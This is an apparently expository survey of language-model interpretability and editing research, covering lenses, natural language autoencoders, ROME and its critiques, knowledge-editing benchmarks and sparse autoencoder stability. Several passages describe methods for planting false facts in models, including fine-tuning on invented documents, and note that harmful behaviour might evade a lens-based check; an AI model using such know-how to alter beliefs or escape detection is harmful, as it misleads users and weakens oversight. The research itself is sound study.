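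The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models, and the J-lens may work only on fairly capable models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, even after being refitted on 150 texts. This is partly expected, because the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token. Gurnee and colleagues had not established whether small models have a J-space that works in the same way.

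### Editing a description and turning it back into an activation

A list of single words cannot express how concepts relate to one another. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use whole paragraphs. Their method trains two copies of the model. The first receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt vector close to the original:

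activation h → text z → rebuilt activation ĥ, with loss |h − ĥ|²

The training loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalized large departures from that starting point. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance in activations.

They tested the descriptions on the rhyme about the carrot and the starving rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. At the end of the first line, the description mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then turned both versions back into activations and took the difference:

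Δ = rebuilt(edited text) − rebuilt(original text)

The researchers added Δ at that one token, scaled to a chosen fraction of the activation's length. When the fraction was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat". In another toy experiment, an edited description changed which replies the model predicted would earn a reward.

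The rhyme experiment shows that the second copy can turn a change in wording into a direction with roughly the intended effect. It is weaker evidence that the original description was accurate. A description the researchers invented could give a similar direction after the same edit, because the subtraction removes most of what the original and edited texts share. Comparing results from the invented description and the model's own would show how much the model's description contributes.

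The descriptions sometimes contain false details. For instance, given a text about a dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the text's theme, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more often true. But only claims about the text are easy to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, since it might still describe something in the model's computation.

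### Concepts without a word

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a token of their own. "Blackmail" appears as the fragment "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they average the activations just before it appears in a text, then adjust for how activations normally vary. Replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven using this lens changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. Using only the first fragments of the names did not. The template lens still needs a list of words chosen in advance, and in early layers it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

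The failed number swaps show that the results can be hard to interpret. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or it may represent a number along a direction that does not match the number's token. In the second case, the lens would miss a concept that the model could still use for reasoning.

Qwen's vocabulary contains Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as 是什么意思 ("what does it mean"). Nanda's team found that this token and three similar ones appear on the lists when the kind of text is unclear, for example after a line that might be prose or verse. Pushing against these tokens' directions made the model worse at working out the context, although it may also have damaged the model more generally. English-language models may well have the same concept, but a lens might miss it because no single English token expresses it.

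Other information has a name but does not reach the J-space. A probe for tense responded strongly to a sentence in the past tense, but "past" ranked far down the J-lens list. Most dictionary features also lie outside the J-space, and many track details such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might also run without the J-space, so an unremarkable J-lens list does not prove that nothing is wrong.

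The two newer methods can also give conflicting results. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. Descriptions from the autoencoder suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". The model still answered in Russian after researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The J-lens gave no words related to Russian at those early positions. "Russian" is an ordinary word, so limits on the J-lens's vocabulary do not explain the difference. The comparison used only one layer, and the autoencoder's descriptions may have been wrong about where the idea first appeared.

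The limit also affects the paper's main claim, that reasoning runs mostly through representations of words. The experiments that split concept vectors are good evidence for concepts with short names, like China and France, but they cannot show that concepts without names work the same way, because the researchers had to know a concept's name to find it and to hold its J-space part fixed. One of the paper's own results suggests that the J-lens misses something. In the first of the layers where the J-space is active, the next MLP amplified the dictionary features most aligned with the J-space more strongly than the J-lens vectors. The researchers think those features may be closer to the directions the model really uses, since a feature does not have to match a single token.

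## Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome by editing a model's weights

When Louapre stopped steering Llama with the Eiffel Tower feature, the model went back to normal. A change to a model's weights lasts, and anyone who copies the model copies the change too.

In the best-known edit of this kind, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, they first looked for the place where a model recalls a fact, then rewrote one matrix there. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger GPT-J. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), is now a poor way to update a model's knowledge, but it is still important because it started an argument about whether a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored.

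### Causal tracing

Causal tracing uses three kinds of run on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right answer is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the first vectors of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
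3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but they put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then run as usual.

They repeat the third run for each token and layer. The effect of an activation is the amount of the right answer's probability that it brings back:

effect = P(answer, with noise and one activation restored) − P(answer, with noise)

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 on the subject's last token recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the model is about to produce the answer there.

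The researchers then restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. Restoring one MLP did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, this brought back 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. When they froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, restoring the residual stream still worked in higher layers but no longer helped in the lowest ones. The answer must therefore depend on what the middle MLPs do with the subject's name.

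Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs retrieve properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt. This pattern holds on average, but individual facts can differ. In the case of who makes Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player".

### Rewriting one fact in one matrix

ROME treats the second matrix of an MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value Wk is the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the tower, we need a new matrix Ŵ that returns a new value v* for the tower's key k* and changes the other stored values as little as possible.

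The researchers get k* by averaging the neuron activations on the subject's name after 50 short random openings. To get v*, they search for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Rome". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The new matrix then follows from a formula:

Ŵ = W + Λuᵀ

u = C⁻¹k*

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (u·k*)

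C is a table, estimated from Wikipedia, that describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + Λ(u·k*), which equals v*.

Suppose keys and values have only two entries. The first entry of a value pushes the model towards "Paris" and the second towards "Rome". W has the rows (5, 0) and (0, 0). The tower's key is (1, 1) and the Louvre's is (1, 0), so both have the value (5, 0), and the model places both in Paris. We want the tower's value to be (0, 5). In ordinary text, the first entry of a key is typically twice as large as the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and, if the entries are uncorrelated, zeros elsewhere. Then:

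- u = (0.25, 1), and u·k* = 1.25
- Λ = (−5, 5) / 1.25 = (−4, 4)
- the change Λuᵀ has the rows (−1, −4) and (1, 4)
- Ŵ has the rows (4, −4) and (1, 4)

The tower's value is now (0, 5), as intended. The Louvre's is (4, 1), so the model still places it in Paris. If we had ignored C and used u = (1, 1), the Louvre's value would have been (2.5, 2.5), halfway between Paris and Rome. C prevents this by putting most of the change on the second entry of the key, which ordinary text uses less.

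Both rows of the change are multiples of u, which is what makes it "rank-one". *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use this pattern to find which layer someone has edited.

### The original scores

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their set of nearly 22,000 false statements. The table gives results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them. The last column covers similar subjects whose answers should not change, such as the Louvre, which should stay in Paris.

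| Method | New answer more likely than old | The same, with the prompt reworded | Old answer still more likely for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| MEND (a second network predicts the weight change) | 99.1% | 65.4% | 37.9% |

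Only ROME did well in all three columns. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It said that another physicist, Robert Millikan, worked in astronomy, as it had before the edit. Volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the new fact than text from limited fine-tuning, though somewhat less fluent.

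The researchers also tried ROME at different layers and tokens. It worked best at the subject's last token, and edits around layer 18 carried over best to new wordings, close to where causal tracing had found the strongest MLP effects. They took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Tracing does not predict where editing works

That match was between averages, whereas *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing and editing results fact by fact, for 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these facts traced to layers well outside the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally edit. The correlation between how strongly a fact traced to a layer and how well an edit there worked was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero at most other layers. If tracing finds where a fact is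 stored, edits at a layer should work best for the facts that trace to it.

They scored each edit by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible increase. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in this score, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%.

Part of this may be a ceiling effect. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little difference between facts for tracing to explain. But the finding also held for reworded prompts, GPT-2 XL and other editing methods. It held too when Hase and colleagues tried erasing or strengthening the original fact, edits for which the fact's location should matter most. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance.

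ROME scores highly at almost every layer. If editing nearly any layer can make the model place the tower in Rome, success at layer 6 is hardly evidence that layer 6 stored the tower's location.

Meng and colleagues have a partial defence. They had conjectured in 2022 that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, so they would expect edits to succeed throughout the middle layers, though the conjecture doesn't cover layers outside that range.

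Hase and colleagues also defend causal tracing to some extent. Causal tracing correctly identified the subject's last token as a good place to edit. They think it shows where information is during a normal run, which may not be where an edit can override it. Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to, which fits a finding from November 2026 that models recall facts along several paths.

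### Does a successful edit confirm a location?

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a case where seemingly excellent evidence for a location was no evidence at all. Earlier researchers had used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model as the location of truthfulness. Adding a direction at these heads made the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch did the same at 16 random heads, and it worked much less well, which would have convinced most readers that the location was right.

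The direction for each head came from the same activations that researchers had used to choose the heads, so the comparison favoured the chosen ones. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing either the chosen heads or the random ones then worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Wang and Veitch also tested 24 random heads one at a time, and five of them were each as effective alone. None of the five had stood out in the probing results.

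This matters for ROME because the method also finds v* by searching for whatever vector produces the desired answer. It matters less for the Golden Gate Bridge feature or the swap from Texas to California, because nobody optimised those directions to change the answer.

Even so, showing where a concept is located requires showing that edits elsewhere fail. The poetry experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku found some such failures, since the edit worked only at the line break. By Wang and Veitch's standard, claiming that the planned rhyme exists only there would also require searching for the best edit at every other token.

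### What follows if the tower is in Rome

If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then it is also in Italy, near the Colosseum, and no longer in Paris. On their project's website, Meng and colleagues give two encouraging examples of the edit carrying over to related facts. Given a prompt about travelling from Berlin to the tower, the edited model treated Rome as the destination. When asked what was near the tower, it suggested places in Rome before mentioning the city.

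Both prompts name the tower, and a forum post, *But is it really in Rome?*, reports that the edit has no effect without the name. When a prompt started from Rome, the model talked about the Colosseum, and when a prompt started from Paris, the model still placed the tower there. After an edit changed the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model still answered "French" if the prompt identified her by one of her films. An edit to what cheese is made from sometimes affected "cheddar" and "feta" but not "fromage".

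This follows from the formula. The edit changes the value of a key k by Λ(u·k), so it has no effect when u·k is zero. "The famous tower in Paris" may produce a key unlike the one for "Eiffel Tower". Meng and colleagues had said that the reverse statement, from Rome to the tower, would need a second edit.

An edit can also fail in the opposite way, when the model gives the new answer to other questions about the subject, as if it answered "Rome" when asked who built the tower. The model looks up the tower before it has read the rest of the question, so the new value is present whatever the question is. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked edited models about other properties of the edited subject. After a ROME edit, Llama 3.1 8B preferred the inserted answer to the right one in 57% of cases, and a Mistral model did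 so in 51%.

Ye and colleagues point out that a single edited sentence fits the rules "the tower's location is Rome" and "whenever the tower comes up, say Rome" equally well. Small engineering choices can affect which rule the model learns. In MEMIT, the usual search for the new vector takes such large steps that the result lies far outside the model's normal range. Taking smaller steps reduced overuse of the new answer more than a method designed to reduce it.

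To answer which country the tower is in after the edit, a model must combine the new fact that the tower is in Rome with the fact that Rome is in Italy. RippleEdits, a benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, tests such combinations. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists the benchmark's six criteria, which also cover other names for the subject and whether the model keeps related facts.

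Edited models have usually done badly on two-step questions when they had to complete a sentence with the answer immediately. Ye and colleagues instead asked chat models such questions as an ordinary user would. After editing with ROME, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55 out of 100, compared with 3 for the unedited model, and the newer Qwen3.5 9B scored 66. The Qwen answers mostly got either full marks (57%) or none (24%).

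In 81% of its correct answers, the edited Qwen worked step by step. For example, it might write that the tower is in Rome, then that Rome is in Italy. The edit supplies only the first statement, and the model's ordinary knowledge supplies the second. These answers are weak evidence that the edit connected the tower with Italy inside the model, because the model could have produced "Italy" from the word "Rome" in its own reply.

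### Editing when the model writes its own answer

In CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer is more likely than the old one, even if the model would write neither. Many later tests were lenient in another way, because they used teacher forcing. The tester feeds in the correct token after each prediction, whatever the model predicted, and stops at the end of the correct answer. If the model gets the first word of a name wrong, it is still given the right one before it predicts the second.

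Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let edited models write freely and had another language model judge the results. Six editing methods, which score about 96% on the usual tests, corrected only 38.5% of Llama 2 7B's wrong answers to real questions. A repaired version of ROME corrected 58.5%, one of the better results.

Most of the difference came from where the reply ended. With Llama 3 8B and no instructions in the prompt, ROME scored 95% when the testers cut each reply to the length of the correct answer, and 48% when the model decided when to stop. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it endlessly or contradicted it. One reply began with the correct "April 1st" and continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

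The gap can be even larger after many edits. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that after 1,000 edits, MEND scored 51.5% when the new answer only had to be more likely than the old one, but 1.8% when the model had to write the new answer and avoid the old one. Some newer work, such as *CrispEdit* (2026), uses the stricter test from Yang and colleagues.

Another test is to negate either the edit or the question, in which case a model that had learned the fact should avoid the new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) concludes from this test that most of the apparent success of current methods comes from shortcuts that don't depend on the question's meaning.

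### Damage from repeated edits

Meng and colleagues designed ROME to change one fact and did not propose it as a way to maintain a model. Its failure after many edits still matters, because an edit that changes only one fact should not prevent a second from working. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row with the repaired version of ROME, each of three models answered only 0.1% of the edited questions correctly. Almost all of the models' answers to unrelated questions changed too. With MEMIT, they found that later edits erased earlier ones within the first hundred.

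Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, suggest a reason. Activations vary widely along some directions and very little along others. A change of 0.1 is negligible along a direction that normally varies by 10, but it is a hundred times the usual amount along one that normally varies by 0.001. They found that a single edit often changes activations by more than their normal variation along many directions, and that further edits add to the distortion. For ROME and MEMIT, larger distortions went with worse performance on most measures. For AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge, they found no significant relationship, so the theory may not cover every kind of damage.

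AlphaEdit also holds up better in practice. Ren and colleagues edited DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason at length, and let it write freely:

| After a sequence of edits | Edited facts correct | Consequences correct |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 7.6% |
| Retrieval, weights unchanged | 90.0% | 45.3% |

Ten edits with ROME lowered the model's average accuracy on reasoning tests by 2.7 points, and a hundred lowered it to nearly zero, while AlphaEdit did little harm. But even AlphaEdit barely outperformed the unedited model on questions about the consequences of an edited fact. The retrieval method, which finds the relevant new fact in a store of texts and puts it in the prompt, beat every method that edits the weights, much as prompting beat feature steering in AxBench.

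The low scores for consequences seem to conflict with the results of Ye and colleagues. One difference is the number of edits, since a single ROME edit scored 18% for consequences on the same model. The test by Ren and colleagues also includes reversed relations and other names for the subject. Step-by-step reasoning helps less with these questions, because the model may never write the name that triggers the edit. In some replies, reasoning also worked against the edit, as the model's chain of thought returned to the old fact.

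### Changing an answer or changing a concept

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use an inserted fact the same way they use facts they had already learned. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the edited model to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and they had a second model argue against the new temperature.

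AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often inserted one aspect or consequence of a fact without the rest, even though the researchers had split each fact into many separate statements. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that treated the false fact as true worked much better. The model used the new temperature in its code and estimates and usually defended it in debate.

This method had limits too. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but labeled it false when asked to find errors in a text. The Eiffel Tower's location is about as well known as the law of gravity, so it may be difficult, by any method, to make a model place the tower in Rome in every context.

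ROME changes one matrix's output for the tower's name. The model's other information about the tower, such as its place among the sights of Paris, doesn't change, so the edited model can put the tower in either city depending on the prompt. Training on thousands of documents changes many more of these associations at once, but it doesn't confine the change to a chosen part of the model, so its success isn't evidence of where the tower's location was stored.

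## Whether features belong to the model or to the method that finds them

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in a dictionary from one training run. If a second run on Claude 3 Sonnet produced no such feature, the feature may reflect only one convenient way to divide up the model's activations, not a unit that the model uses. Outsiders cannot run this test on Claude 3 Sonnet, but researchers have trained many dictionaries on open models and compared them.

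### Training the same dictionary twice

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two dictionaries that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 features and learned from the activations of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

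The features in a dictionary have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs them to maximize the average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, but it is far above chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.15.

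Only 42% of the features were shared between two dictionaries trained from different random seeds. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even across nine dictionaries, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the features in one had no match in any of the other eight. Unmatched features were harder to interpret on average, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was 0.10.

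These dictionaries used the TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features on each token and sets the rest to zero. Dictionaries trained with a penalty on feature strengths, like the one for Claude 3 Sonnet that contains the bridge feature, agreed more with each other. But agreement fell as dictionaries grew, and the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary is about a thousand times larger than the pair from Pythia, so we can't tell from these figures whether the bridge feature would appear again if the dictionary were retrained.

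Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other runs had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7, using decoder vectors only. They also compared several kinds of dictionary:

| Kind of dictionary | Features active per token | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% of runs |
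|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| A learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most reproducible kind of dictionary also reconstructed the activations least accurately. Longer training made TopK dictionaries more stable, but about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

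The unstable features, which differed between seeds, were mostly minor in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage. Many unstable features respond to fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

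### Different features in the same plane

Two dictionaries can share no features and still represent the same activations. Suppose a model's activations for a concept lie in a plane. One dictionary covers the plane with three features that point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either can rebuild every point in the plane exactly, with at most two features active. But the closest features across the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none would count as a match under a threshold of 0.7.

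Gerasimov and colleagues think many unstable features arise this way. They built artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Nearly every run recovered the other 80, but a learned feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run.

The evidence from GPT-2 is less direct. The unstable features from different runs occupy similar regions of activation space, but this is weak evidence because the regions take up about 60% of the available dimensions by the researchers' measure, and two random regions that large would overlap heavily anyway. A classifier trained to recognise one dictionary's unstable features from their directions worked almost as well on another dictionary. This is better evidence, since it would be hard to explain if those features pointed in random directions.

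### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

The early critic who objected to the bridge feature's label also checked whether the same features appear in dictionaries of different sizes. Anthropic had published a list of safety-related features, 22 of which came from the smallest dictionary. By the critic's count, only 7 of these reappeared in some form in the largest dictionary. The critic took this as evidence that the method doesn't find a consistent set of features.

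Another reader doubted that the list was exhaustive, and was 80% confident that a search of the largest dictionary would find counterparts for at least some of the missing features. The critic agreed this was plausible. The doubt is justified because selected examples can show that a feature is present but not that it is absent. The tally therefore supports only "at least 7".

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) systematically compares dictionaries of different sizes. It defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

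One test of completeness is to add features from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, one at a time. If the reconstruction improves, the smaller dictionary was missing information. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary half the size. One of these responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

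One test of whether features are atomic used a second autoencoder, trained on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein was rebuilt from directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The sparsity penalty encourages such compounds because it favors having fewer features active. A dictionary can represent a blue square with one feature for "blue" and another for "square", but a single "blue square" feature means one fewer is active.

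This is good evidence against a single correct dictionary size, but weaker evidence that the model has no unit for Einstein. The basic directions explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. If the model did have an Einstein unit, its direction might well be close to those for scientists and Germans, and the unexplained variance could be specific to Einstein.

### A feature for the letter S that misses "short"

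Absorption occurs when a broad feature stays inactive because a narrower one represents the same information in its place. It is easiest to see in spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. The clearest case in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) comes from a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in which feature 6,510 is active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Gemma can still spell "short", and a linear probe detects the S in its activations.

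Feature 1,085, which responds to the word "short", is active instead. Its direction includes about a fifth as much of the probe's "starts with S" direction as feature 6,510's does. But it is about five times as strong on this word, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. When the researchers asked Gemma for the word's first letter, ablating feature 1,085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the S component from its direction, ablating it no longer had a significant effect.

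As with the blue square, the sparsity penalty favours one feature that carries both "short" and "starts with S" over two separate ones. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more in wider and sparser dictionaries. The dictionary is at fault here, since the probe finds the S in "short" as it does in other words. Absorption can also mislead an experimenter who sets feature 6,510 to zero. Gemma would still be able to spell "short", and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need to represent the letter.

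### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that a dictionary trained on a network with random weights often looks no worse than one trained on a real model, even though the random network has learned no concepts. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, along with copies of these models with randomised weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each dictionary, then used the labels to judge where each feature was active.

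In the larger models, labels for features from the random copies scored about as well as labels for features from the trained ones. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced every token's vector with fresh noise. A random network still receives the same vector each time "bridge" appears, so a dictionary can learn a feature for that word, and "the word bridge" is an accurate label for it.

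In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high interpretability score does not by itself show that a feature reflects something the model learned. They do not conclude that all features are meaningless.

Comparing dictionaries trained with different seeds reveals a difference between trained and random models that the scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a random GPT-2, most of the features that were stable across seeds disappeared. There is also some evidence that the bridge feature belongs to the model, because it responds to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it, and we would not expect a random network to represent these alike.

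### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts may not fit a single feature. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2. They grouped the features of existing GPT-2 dictionaries by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time, and looked for shapes that do not split into independent parts. The group for days of the week ranked ninth out of 1,000 on their test. They also found a circle for the months, and found both circles in Mistral 7B.

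If Monday is at angle 0, each later day is another 51.4 degrees around, and a day n places after Monday has the position

(cos(360° × n/7), sin(360° × n/7))

Tuesday and Sunday both have the value 0.62 along the horizontal direction, so that direction doesn't distinguish them. Every other single direction in the plane also loses part of the order of the days. Placing a day on the circle takes two numbers.

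To see whether models use the circle, the researchers gave them 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 right, about what guessing would give. So a clear shape in a model's activations does not show that the model can calculate with it.

In Mistral and Llama, the researchers then edited the activation at the word "Monday". They moved its position on the circle to another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. If the new position is Thursday's, the model should answer "Saturday". In early layers, the edit worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day.

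The plane from the unlabelled dictionary worked nearly as well as the circle they had fitted using the correct days. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane put the new answer 2.0 logits ahead of the old one on average, compared with 2.6 for the fitted circle. When they reused both at layer 6, the plane still gave a lead of 2.3, while the fitted circle had no effect. Individual features may be arbitrary here, but the plane they span seems to be a real part of the model.

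### Seven days or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also saw that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday, as if points between two days on the circle represented times of day. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and found little support for it. Times of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as unrelated phrases such as "very rainy". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

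Moving the activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 barely changed the output near each day, but changed it quickly in between. When a sentence was ambiguous between two days, its activation stayed in line with one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, rather than landing between the two.

This looks more like seven directions, each with its own strength, than a continuous ring, which partly preserves the ordinary idea of a feature. But weekdays are already discrete, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether colours, which vary continuously, behave the same way.

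The calculation also does not happen on the circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August's position by six places. It combines the two numbers at layer 18, at the last token, where the researchers could not find a circle for the answer. One appeared only at layers 22 to 25.

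To check this, they copied part of the activation from the sum "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the August question into a sum produced 14, or sometimes 114. The prediction held in over 60% of cases, counting answers with extra hundreds as correct. An optimiser selected which part to copy, so the dormant-pathway objection applies. But it selected the parts for sums and months separately, and a pathway the model never uses would be unlikely to transfer answers so well between the two.

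### How a dictionary covers a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied how dictionaries handle curved shapes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They also found such shapes in Llama for ages, temperatures and colours. In the tidiest case, a small group of features spans the whole shape and is active at every point on it. Each feature can instead cover one stretch of the curve, as a "Monday" feature would.

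Dictionaries trained on artificial mixtures of known shapes gave the tidy result only when about four features were active at a time. When fewer were active, features were spread across unrelated shapes, and when many more were active, redundant features clustered at the same points. Dictionaries for real models mostly showed a mix of the two arrangements.

Bhalla and colleagues use this to explain two familiar failures. Different seeds give different sets of features because many sets can cover the same curve. Pushing along one feature moves the activation in a straight line, which soon leaves the curve. They could recover the artificial shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This is less reliable in real models because many features respond to more than one thing.

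### Why a successful edit doesn't settle the question

This disagreement may mean that features are artefacts of the method, with boundaries that depend on the seed, the dictionary size and the penalty. Or the model may have a definite structure that each dictionary captures only in part. An edit may not settle the question, even though we might expect an artefact to be unable to control a model.

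An edit can work even when the feature it uses is not the direction the model uses. Suppose two dictionaries contain bridge features with a cosine similarity of 0.7, and the model's later layers respond to the direction halfway between them. Each feature has a similarity of 0.92 with that halfway direction, so pushing the activation 200 units along either feature moves it 184 units along the halfway direction. Both edits would make the model talk about the bridge, although neither dictionary contains the direction the model uses. The weekday edits have a similar limit. They showed that later layers read the day from the circle, but did not reveal that the model then does ordinary addition.

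According to Hoang and colleagues' summary, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that dictionaries with weights frozen at random values did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. One possible reason is that such tests can combine many features from a very large set, and even random directions can add up to a useful edit if there are enough to choose from. The bridge experiment is less exposed to this problem because it used a single feature whose label the researchers had fixed beforehand.

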